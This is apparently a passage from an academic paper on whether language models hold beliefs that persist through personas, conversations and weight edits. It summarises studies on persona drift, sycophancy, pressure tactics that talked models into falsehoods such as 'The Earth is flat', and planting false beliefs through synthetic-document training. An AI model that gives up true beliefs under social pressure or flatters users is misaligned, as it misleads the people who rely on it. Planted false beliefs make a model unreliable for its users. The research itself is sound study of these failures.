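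*This Is So Claude! (2026)* cautions that a persona vector is only a direction researchers construct from a contrast they chose, and doesn't by itself show where one persona ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin accept that, besides vectors, they need separate regions in which models tend to settle.

Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and compared the average activations for each role. It took 4 directions to account for 70 per cent of the variation in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. The main direction ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher, to roles such as ghost and demon. When a model was repeatedly asked about its own experience in a conversation, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, and it began to say that it was conscious. When the researchers limited this movement, the model no longer said so. Beckmann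 and Butlin call the region it moved towards "Aura", which is Chalmers's name for the conscious companions that people describe in emails to him.

They also cite evidence that different kinds of harmful training push models towards nearly the same "evil" persona, and that models are hard to bring back from it. This suggests that models tend to settle into certain personas. It is less clear whether these personas have boundaries, since the steady movement towards Aura would fit a gradual transition just as well.

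For our purposes, it matters most whether a model's beliefs change with its persona. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that the direction for truth in a model's activations depends on the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that models' representations of truth stayed largely the same when the models merely played historical figures. So a model playing Charles Darwin probably doesn't acquire Darwin's beliefs, but a deeper change of persona might give it new beliefs.

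Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting minds by persona. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. Anna's conversation contains three such minds: the small model's assistant, the large model's assistant and Aura. On the *model-persona view*, a mind consists of the mechanisms that produce a persona in a given model, wherever they are active. Anna again meets three minds, but each is also talking to many other people. If she lost her account and later got the large model to be Aura again, she would meet a new mind on the first view and the same one on the second.

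The instance-persona view has trouble with memory. In the sixth reply, Aura can still draw on everything the large model stored during the fifth, including about the bakery, so on this view she would begin with someone else's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare her case to that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories and we still count him as the same man. Keeling and Street think a character can survive gradual drift, but that a sudden "jailbreak", a prompt that overrides the model's usual behaviour, may replace one character with another.

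The model-persona view has the opposite problem, because nothing connects one conversation with the next unless the system saves notes. One user may convince Aura of something while another convinces her of the opposite. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the two conversations are like branches of one mind, and that disagreement between branches is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person can usually combine what they learned at different times, and the branches cannot, which seems a good reason to count them as two believers. For example, if one branch learns that the bakery is closed all March, and another learns that the party is on 20 March, neither can conclude that the bakery is closed on the day of the party.

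### Choosing a count for a purpose

In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain that much of the literature assumes an answer about the identity of language models without explaining how to count them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the paper argues that we can count at different levels in different contexts, just as we can count two copies of a bakery's notice as two tokens or as one type.

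Anna wants the sixth reply to take account of her first message, so counting threads suits her purpose. An engineer looking for the internal state that stores the information about the bakery should count virtual instances, since one model can't use another's keys and values. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from telling people it is conscious may do best to consider personas.

We can choose which of these entities to talk about according to our purposes, but our choice can't give it beliefs. Whether the virtual instance has a state that works like a belief depends on what happens inside it, or at least on how well we can predict it. If any of these entities were conscious, it would be very odd for the number of conscious subjects to depend on what we wanted to know.

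A pluralist has to ask what people mean when they say that "the model" believes something. "The model believes that Paris is in France" is usually about the weights, or about what nearly any instance would say as the assistant. "The model believes that Anna's bakery is closed" can only be about her conversation. "The model believes that it is conscious" might be true of Aura and false of the assistant one reply earlier. It is easy to go wrong by combining such claims:

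The model believes that Anna's bakery is closed, and it is talking to a million people. So a million people are talking to something that believes the bakery is closed.

Both premises could be true, but the first is about a thread or a virtual instance, and the second is about the weights. Confusing these entities can also mislead us about how long a belief lasts. The weights existed before Anna's first message and will probably still exist after she closes the window, but it doesn't follow that any entity will still believe that her bakery is closed.

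## Whether a belief lasts through one conversation

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether it has conscious experiences, and it says no. After twenty messages about the nature of the self, she asks again, and it says yes. The company has not switched models or moved the conversation, so one virtual instance gave both answers. Anna would probably say the chatbot changed its mind, but there are other ways to describe what happened.

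- *Change of mind:* something that believed it was not conscious has given up that belief and now believes the opposite.
- *Change of role:* the model has started to play a character who claims to be conscious, and whatever it took to be true before, it still does.
- *Failed probe:* researchers read the change from the model's activations, but their probe has stopped tracking what the model believes.
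- *No belief to begin with:* the model had no belief about its own consciousness, or has no beliefs at all, so it had nothing to keep or lose.

These can overlap. For example, a change of role might make a probe fail. If each persona is a separate believer, a change of role could also bring in a new believer without any believer changing its beliefs.

### Readings that turn upside down

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for changes like this inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The right answer was "yes" for about half of them. They gave the model each question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at that one-word answer. This let them see how the model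 represents even answers it would never give. They trained a probe on 90 per cent of the questions to tell factual answers from the rest, and kept the other 10 per cent for testing.

They summarise the probe's readings with a margin score. For question qᵢ, let aᵢ⁺ be the factual answer, aᵢ⁻ the other answer, and φ the score that the probe gives to a question and answer together. Then

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

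If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false answer scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total margin means the probe now gives the false answers higher factuality scores overall than the true ones.

The researchers gave Gemma a short exchange in which a user declares that it is opposite day, and the scripted replies say that America's largest companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is bigger than the Sun. This was enough to turn the margin on the test questions negative. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, and Gemma's belief about sound in a vacuum probably hadn't changed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the true answer "factual"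 every time.

They used this sturdier probe on two longer conversations. In one, published by Shanahan and Singler in 2024, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers put each into its context as if it had. In both cases, the margin for general questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

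| Questions | Correct with empty context | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The readings changed in a similar way when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and barely present in a 4-billion-parameter version.

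Gemma seems to have had some beliefs on these topics before either conversation, since it did much better than the roughly 50% it would have scored by guessing. But it was less reliable on these topics than on general facts, so it may have held those beliefs weakly. The scoring for consciousness is also disputable because it counts "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" We could test whether the model had a belief to begin with by asking it for Smolin and Wilder's mixture of probabilities, choices and bets before the conversation, and checking whether a single degree of belief predicts its answers.

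The best evidence for a change of role comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings swung back and forth each time the speaker changed. We would expect something like this from an actor reading both parts, but it would be very strange for a person to change their mind whenever it was their opponent's turn to speak.

The readings also changed less when the model read about a claim than when it appeared to have made the claim itself in conversation. They barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also called Gemma, but still much less than in the conversations.

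In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that this has been an evaluation and asks for a review, and the reply criticises what the chatbot said earlier. The margin on chakras recovered substantially but not completely. Lampinen and colleagues take this as further evidence of role-play, though we would see the same recovery if someone recognised a mistake and changed their mind back. The two-sided argument is more convincing evidence because nobody in it admits to a mistake.

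The role-play explanation lacks evidence that the model keeps its original view while playing a role. We can check that an actor still knows he isn't Hamlet by talking to him in the interval. The equivalent check for Gemma was the reading meant to show what the model really took to be true, and that reading reversed.

### Better probes and better questions

The original view might still be present somewhere this probe could not detect it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as the ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They placed a true answer and a false one after the same instructions to play the character, so that a probe could not use the instructions to tell them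 apart.

The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, three of the earlier probes they tested scored below that. Further tests suggested that many probes were tracking whether an answer was likely or whether it followed instructions. The researchers' own probe, trained partly on cases where the model was instructed to answer falsely, scored 0.976. So while the model was set up to play a flat-earther, its activations still carried the information that the Earth is round.

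This shows that a role and a default belief can exist side by side, at least in single exchanges, but not that they did in the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had tried much the same remedy by training their probe on opposite-day questions, and it still reversed its ranking of true and false answers. Perhaps those questions were too narrow, or perhaps a long conversation changes more in the model than a one-line instruction does. von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested gradual drift over many turns. But one of their three models was Gemma 3 27B, so the obvious next step is to run their probe on the chakras conversation. If it kept ranking the true answers higher, that would mean the earlier probe had failed and the model was playing a role. If its ranking also reversed, we still wouldn't know whether the model's belief had changed or this probe had failed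 too.

There are other reasons to doubt the earlier probe. Lampinen and colleagues could make Gemma answer "yes" more often by pushing its activations along a related direction. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, though after the consciousness conversation it still worked as before. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a probe was trained on the first answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's score later rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. It seemed to track whichever answer the model had settled on, though this result did not hold up well on most of the other models tested.

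We can also use better questions to test whether a model has changed its mind. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models the personas of historical figures who believed things we now know to be false. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They had the model assert such a claim, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

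They compared three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B. The first used 300 sample answers in character, and the second used a longer course of character training. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. They tested that model on harmful falsehoods instead of outdated science. In the table, a shift of 1 would move a claim from the typical reading for a false statement to the typical reading for a true one.

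| Training | Shift in truth reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | up to 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model that learned from sample answers could sound very like Darwin, but it usually backed down under the mildest challenge, often while staying in character. The other two models stood by their claims much more often. Probes and questions can each mislead, but a change of belief is a better explanation when a model's probe readings have moved and it also defends the new claim and draws conclusions from it.

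We could easily add these two questions to the chakras conversation by challenging the model's claims about healing energy, then asking in passing what someone with a broken ankle should do. If it recommended a hospital and didn't mention chakras, that would be some evidence that it had only been playing a part.

### Shifts after arguing and after reading

Other researchers have measured changes from the outside. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ask a model a question, have it do something that fills its context, and ask again. Let x be the question, y the model's answer, a an action it chooses and c the added context, with ∅ for no context. A belief shift is then a change in either of two probabilities:

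p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)
p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c).

The action is a choice that implies an opinion, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism.

This definition is very broad, so a shift in belief needn't be a fault or a change of mind. If Anna tells a chatbot that the bakery is closed and the chatbot then says so, its belief has shifted, but it has only learned something.

In one condition, the model being tested debated a question with another model, and in a second, the other model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it. The questions in these two conditions were about moral dilemmas and whether to help with possibly unsafe requests. In the other conditions, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them itself, and then answered 51 questions about politics. The table gives the percentage of answers that shifted, followed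 by the percentage of actions that shifted. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on facts and information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
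| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

We can't conclude that arguing has more effect than reading, because the questions were different. Also, a model that first refuses a request and later agrees to help has changed its policy, which may not involve a belief about the world. But the shifts are not just random variation. Only 1.7 per cent of GPT-5's political answers changed after it did its own research, so it must answer those questions fairly consistently.

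It is natural to say that GPT-5 changed its mind when it switched sides after being given relevant facts, but that description fits the reading results less well. To find out which passages mattered, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 shifted on 90 per cent of the questions after reading conservative texts, and it still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. If the arguments about gun control had changed its mind about gun control, removing them should have made a difference. It seems more as if the model picked up the general outlook of the texts and answered accordingly, which is closer to a change of role. But people also form opinions this way, so the result doesn't rule out a change of mind.

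Geng and colleagues didn't use a probe, so a probe can't have failed here. But a model's answers can also stop reflecting its beliefs, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that what a model says and does may differ from what it believes internally.

A single degree of belief could produce the differences between answers and actions, so they don't show that there was no belief to begin with. GPT-5 shifted more in what it said and Claude more in what it did. In the persuasion tests, the answers changed within the first few rounds, while the actions went on changing for longer. Suppose a model's confidence in a claim falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.2. It might stop endorsing the claim at 0.5 and stop acting on it only at 0.3. We could check this by asking for all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's outputs after each round. If a single degree of belief, changing from round to round, predicted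 all the outputs throughout, the model would have had a belief-like state that changed. If it predicted them at the start but not at the end, whatever state the model started with would not have lasted through the conversation.

A model might also change its answer just to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong answer was right. Sometimes they told the model that the user would see its answer, and sometimes that only an independent grader would. The user's claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way.

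Who made the claim mattered more. The models moved further towards a wrong answer when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and further still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. This looks like changing one's mind badly, by giving testimony too much weight. Training might instead have given the models a habit of agreeing whether or not anyone is watching, but that habit would have to be sensitive to how reliable the source is, and it would then start to resemble belief revision. It would also be useful to add a private grader to the debates and the chakras conversation.

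### Pressure on basic facts

People easily revise some beliefs, such as where a friend lives, but hardly ever revise others, such as that two and two make four. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) call the second kind core beliefs because so many other beliefs depend on them. Sokol and colleagues expect someone with a core belief to keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it.

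They tried to talk models into five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no evidence for any of these. Instead, they used four kinds of pressure:

- *Epistemic:* the model only repeats its training data and can't check it, so it doesn't know anything.
- *Relational:* the user is a friend or partner, and friends trust each other.
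- *Concession exploitation:* the model has already admitted that it might be wrong, so it should stop adding qualifications.
- *Meta-argumentative:* the model keeps conceding points and then slipping away, so its replies are evasions.

The researchers counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment. They did not count statements that it could not be certain if it kept affirming the truth, or answers it presented as hypothetical. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, running each model five times on each falsehood.

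All the October models gave way on everything, usually within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and pointed out what the user was doing. They gave way only to the philosophical arguments, sometimes after the user had also criticised how they were arguing. They typically conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied this to the particular fact.

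The newer models did better, but we can't say by how much, because the study counts a model as having capitulated if it did so in even one of five runs. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight more recent models capitulated. After a user pushed a wrong answer three times in a row, the models had adopted it in only 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts. The two studies are compatible, since the first tested whether a determined user could ever talk a model out of a basic fact and the second measured how often ordinary insistence works.

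Yang and colleagues also found a clear case of models having no belief to start with. On hard logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 per cent of those about puzzles they could not. In most conversations about the puzzles they could not reliably solve, the model had no worked-out view to abandon. When the researchers let two of the models reason for as long as possible, neither conceded on any reasoning problem. The lack of a worked-out view can't explain why models concede on 2 + 2 = 4, which every model could defend at length.

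The two main explanations for the results on the five basic facts are therefore a change of mind and a change of role. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to accept the falsehood merely as a hypothesis, but they admit that a model might have pretended without saying so. They also stress that they did not test people in the same conversations. They conclude only that these five propositions did not behave like core beliefs.

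### A transcript and the norm against capricious change

In one conversation, a user asks DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to be vulnerable, accept that the Earth is flat and take a risk "just between us". The model agrees, writing that "there is nothing left to hide behind" and then, "The Earth is flat."

This looks like a textbook case of changing one's mind capriciously. Under Goodman and Gray's norm, a thinker who has gained no relevant information should not use a coordinated representation to believe the opposite of what they believed before. We can check each part of the norm against the transcript:

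1. *There was an earlier belief.* Every conversation in the study began with the model rejecting the falsehood and affirming the truth, so it at least said that the Earth was round.
2. *The model gained no relevant information.* The user's plea was a reason to be kind to the user and had no bearing on the shape of the Earth. The user's word might count as testimony, but the model already had that when it first rejected the claim.
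3. *The representations were coordinated.* Both statements were about the Earth, and nothing suggests that the model took them to be about two different planets.
4. *There is now an opposite belief.* The transcript shows only that the model said the Earth was flat.

If the last point holds, the model broke the norm. It also came close to meeting Hoerl's further condition for changing one's mind, which is that the thinker knows about the change. It wrote "I am putting it down" as it gave up its earlier position. If the model was playing along, it broke no such norm, because people can say what they like in a game without being irrational. If a new persona had taken over and personas are separate believers, the persona that called the Earth flat had never believed otherwise. If the model has no beliefs, the norm doesn't apply to it.

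The norm permits a move from belief to doubt, so it would also excuse some of the other cases in which models gave in. Under this norm, models that only suspended judgment about the Earth's shape would have done nothing wrong, which seems too lenient.

We could test the last point by continuing the conversation. It seems better to ask about something other than the Earth's shape, such as how much fuel a plane needs to fly non-stop from Sydney to Santiago. The distance is about 11,000 kilometres on a globe and more than twice that on the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre. A model that had just declared the Earth flat and then planned for 11,000 kilometres would still be relying on a round one. Asking the model to explain sunsets on a flat Earth wouldn't be enough. In another of the transcripts, GPT-4o describes a Sun that circles overhead like a lamp, and Sokol and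 colleagues point out that someone merely supposing the Earth was flat could do the same.

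## Whether a belief lasts from one conversation to the next

Suppose a chatbot agrees with Anna that the Earth is flat, and she starts a new conversation the next morning. The chatbot will presumably answer that the Earth is round, and it will have no information about her bakery. The new conversation doesn't include the old context, so a belief can carry over only through the model's weights or saved text.

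A belief in the weights can last without anything passing between conversations. The weights that led the model to say on Monday that the Earth is round are still there on Tuesday, much as Anna's standing belief about the bakery was there on days when she didn't think of it. But each new conversation brings different wording and topics, and a belief that held up only in familiar contexts would hardly count as a standing belief.

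### How a belief fares alongside others

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a way to measure how stable a model's beliefs are. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure, because it hasn't ruled out an incompatible claim.

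The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb holds that a belief should stay sufficiently probable given anything else that the thinker doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree. Let X be the set of statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, leaving out the belief P itself, and let t be the threshold for belief. The graded stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X).

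If X contains 1,000 statements and P stays above the threshold given 880 of them, its stability is 0.88.

To estimate this, the researchers trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. They counted statements labeled "true" as beliefs and those labeled "neither" as suspended judgments, and included both in X. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any of the model's beliefs. For Pr(P | x), they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and probed its activations again.

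They tested 12 models, three each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. The table gives the median of the models' average stabilities. The last column shows how much of the variation in stability could be predicted from the belief's probability alone.

| Kind of statement | Example | Median stability | Predictable from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
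| City locations | Surat is in India | 0.88 | 46% |
| Medical indications | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | 0.71 | 39% |
| Word definitions | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich | 0.74 | 47% |

The medical figure seems low, because most of the other statements are about different drugs and shouldn't make a difference. Either many of these beliefs are fragile, or the probe is less accurate on the longer sentences.

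Stability has some connection with behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, then challenged the model three times about each. In each subject, 10 of the 12 models changed their confidence more, on average, for the less stable beliefs, but most of the individual differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. Estimating the conditional probabilities differently also pushed the scores towards 1, so a stability of 0.88 doesn't mean that a belief has an 88 per cent chance of surviving until tomorrow. All the readings come from models whose weights never changed. They measure how widely a model holds a belief, which is a reason to expect the belief to reappear in a new conversation, but nobody followed a belief from one conversation to another.

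### Beliefs implanted by further training

Developers can also change the weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and measured what they call belief depth. A deep belief affects how the model does related tasks, holds up when challenged, and produces activations similar to those for things the model already knew.

They used 24 false facts, most of the time implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's having turned down a move to a new league. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

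- *Prompting:* they put a persuasive statement of the fact in the instructions before the conversation, choosing the best of 20 versions. This leaves the weights alone.
- *Model editing:* an algorithm alters selected weights to link a subject with a new object, for example to change the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- *Synthetic documents:* they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and the like that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

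To see whether the cake belief affected related tasks, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, except with the most absurd facts, while model editing did badly.

The researchers then challenged the beliefs by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four rounds. Prompted beliefs often collapsed, but beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived. Giving the model more time to reason made little difference to the beliefs from synthetic documents, and an ordinary truth probe classified them as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A probe that the researchers trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods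 could still identify all but the most plausible ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it identified, since the probe may have detected something about the style of the invented documents.

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. So Slocum and colleagues produced states that work very much like beliefs, by a process that depends little on how trustworthy the evidence looks. A person who acquired a belief this way would be gullible, but would still have the belief.

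The gravity case is harder to describe because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

### When a fact changes and its consequences don't

A model can also learn to state a new fact but keep reasoning from the old one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives an example in which further training teaches a model that a woman called Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model gives her new citizenship when asked. But if someone asks who the head of state of her country is, without naming the country, the model gives the head of state of her old country, or sometimes just answers "Japan".

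Shi tested three models on 213 questions of this kind, without letting them write out any reasoning. After ordinary further training, the models could state the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but answered only about 30 per cent of the questions that depended on them. Even with the original facts, they answered only a little over half of the same questions correctly.

The explanation seems to be where the model stores the change. To answer the second question, the model uses a representation of "the country she is a citizen of" formed in its middle layers, but training on the new fact mostly alters what happens near the output. At a layer where the model was still using this representation, the representation was closer to the new answer than to the old one for only 38 per cent of the questions. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new answer, one model's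 accuracy roughly doubled. A training method that directly targets the middle layers raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than the models' accuracy on facts they already knew.

Edits can change too many other facts as well as too few. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether the facts that should change along with an edit do so. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, on this test, typical methods updated about 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed and disturbed about 65 per cent of those that shouldn't have.

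When a model is given a new fact, it isn't always clear what else should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a theory. Suppose a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American or both could be Canadian, and the new fact doesn't favour either answer.

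Even when the right consequences of an edit are obvious, Hase and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to draw them because the editing method is bad, because the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or because it is only simulating the many people who wrote its training text, in which case it isn't clear whose beliefs the edit was meant to change. They also doubt that a few steps of training on one sentence would engage whatever ability a model has to revise its beliefs. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from editing. If a surgeon altered Anna's brain so that she said "Lena Hart is Japanese" but changed nothing else, we would conclude that the surgeon had failed to give her the belief, not that she had never had any beliefs about Lena Hart.

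### No belief, or a fragmented one

Models can give mismatched answers even when no one has edited them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". More precisely, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), models that learned a relation in one direction fail to answer the reversed question, even though the original fact supports the answer.

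People can also recall a piece of information when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If they ask who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name. It would be odd to say that Jack has no belief about where she lives. Elga and Rayo use an "access table", which lists the information a person can use in each kind of situation.

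| Situation | What Jack can use |
|---|---|
| He has the name and needs the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He has the apartment and needs the name | Nothing relevant |

On this view, Jack's beliefs are fragmented. (Fragments aren't the same as mental files. Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that the two play distinct but complementary roles. Jack could have a single file on Beatrice and be able to open it only from her name.)

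Fragments can also conflict. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) discusses David Lewis's admission that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan imagines Lewis relying on different beliefs depending on where he was standing. The reversal curse resembles Jack's case, since the model can't retrieve the answer. The model that answers "Japan" but reasons from Lena Hart's old country is closer to Lewis's case.

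Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that talk of fragments makes a theory of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. Access tables raise a similar worry, because if we can add a row for every question, we can draw up a table for any set of answers, including random ones. Elga and Rayo reply that a good table has to cover as much behaviour as possible while remaining reasonably systematic.

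This suggests how to tell a fragmented belief from no belief. For the model with the false law of gravity, we could try a table with two rows, one for solving problems and one for looking for mistakes. If the table correctly predicted the model's answers to new questions of both kinds, it would be useful to say that the model believed the law for one purpose and not for the other. If we needed a new row each time somebody reworded a question, it would be better to say that the model had no belief on the subject.

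By this standard, capable models often have beliefs that aren't fragmented. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's answers to sixteen differently framed questions from one number. If different questions drew on different beliefs, adding a second number should have improved the predictions, but it didn't. Consistency depends on the subject. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier work by Moore and colleagues, who reworded and translated questions and found models reasonably consistent on simple facts but less consistent on controversial questions.

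We can also answer Norby better for language models than for people, because we can look inside a model for whatever underlies the table. Shi found a representation in the middle layers that still resembled the old answer, and changing it changed what the model concluded. In that case, the fragments could be identified with something inside the model.

People can often combine their fragments. Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend didn't need to learn anything new to see the mistake. A model might do something similar if allowed to write "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" before naming the head of state, since it can usually do each step separately.

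### Otto's notebook and an agent's notes

The weights contain nothing about Anna's bakery, so a new conversation will have that information only if it is saved as text. Suppose Anna uses an agent that can keep files. On Monday she tells it that the bakery is closed all March, and at the end of the session it writes in a file, "Bakery closed all March. Order Ben's cake from the supermarket." On Wednesday the system puts the file into the context of a new session, and the agent orders the cake from the supermarket.

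Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss a human case like this in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, sees that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, as someone with a good memory would have, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

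Clark and Chalmers think only some written records hold beliefs. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it, rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically trusts what he finds.

The agent meets the first condition, availability, very well if the system loads its notes at the start of every session. If the agent has to decide to search a folder of several thousand files, it may order a cake from the bakery without checking them.

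A model can read a short note almost instantly, and it can often use the information better than information edited into its weights. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared methods on RippleEdits using the model Qwen2.5-7B. Looking facts up in text scored 0.44, while three methods that alter or add weights scored between 0.14 and 0.17. Even when it looked facts up, the model failed to draw many of their consequences.

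*Automatic trust* is the most doubtful of the three. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a labelled section of a model's instructions. In one test, the unmodified model Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but it did so without citing the instructions as its source in only 8 per cent of all responses.

Citing a source isn't a sign of disbelief, though. Anna believed that the bakery was closed because she had read a notice, and she could have cited that notice if asked. The model's activations give better evidence of distrust. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into words the model is disposed to produce, and words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the unmodified model dealt with these facts. But many of the facts, unlike a note about a bakery's holidays, contradicted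 what the model had learned in training. Otto would also hesitate if he read in his notebook that light travels more slowly than sound.

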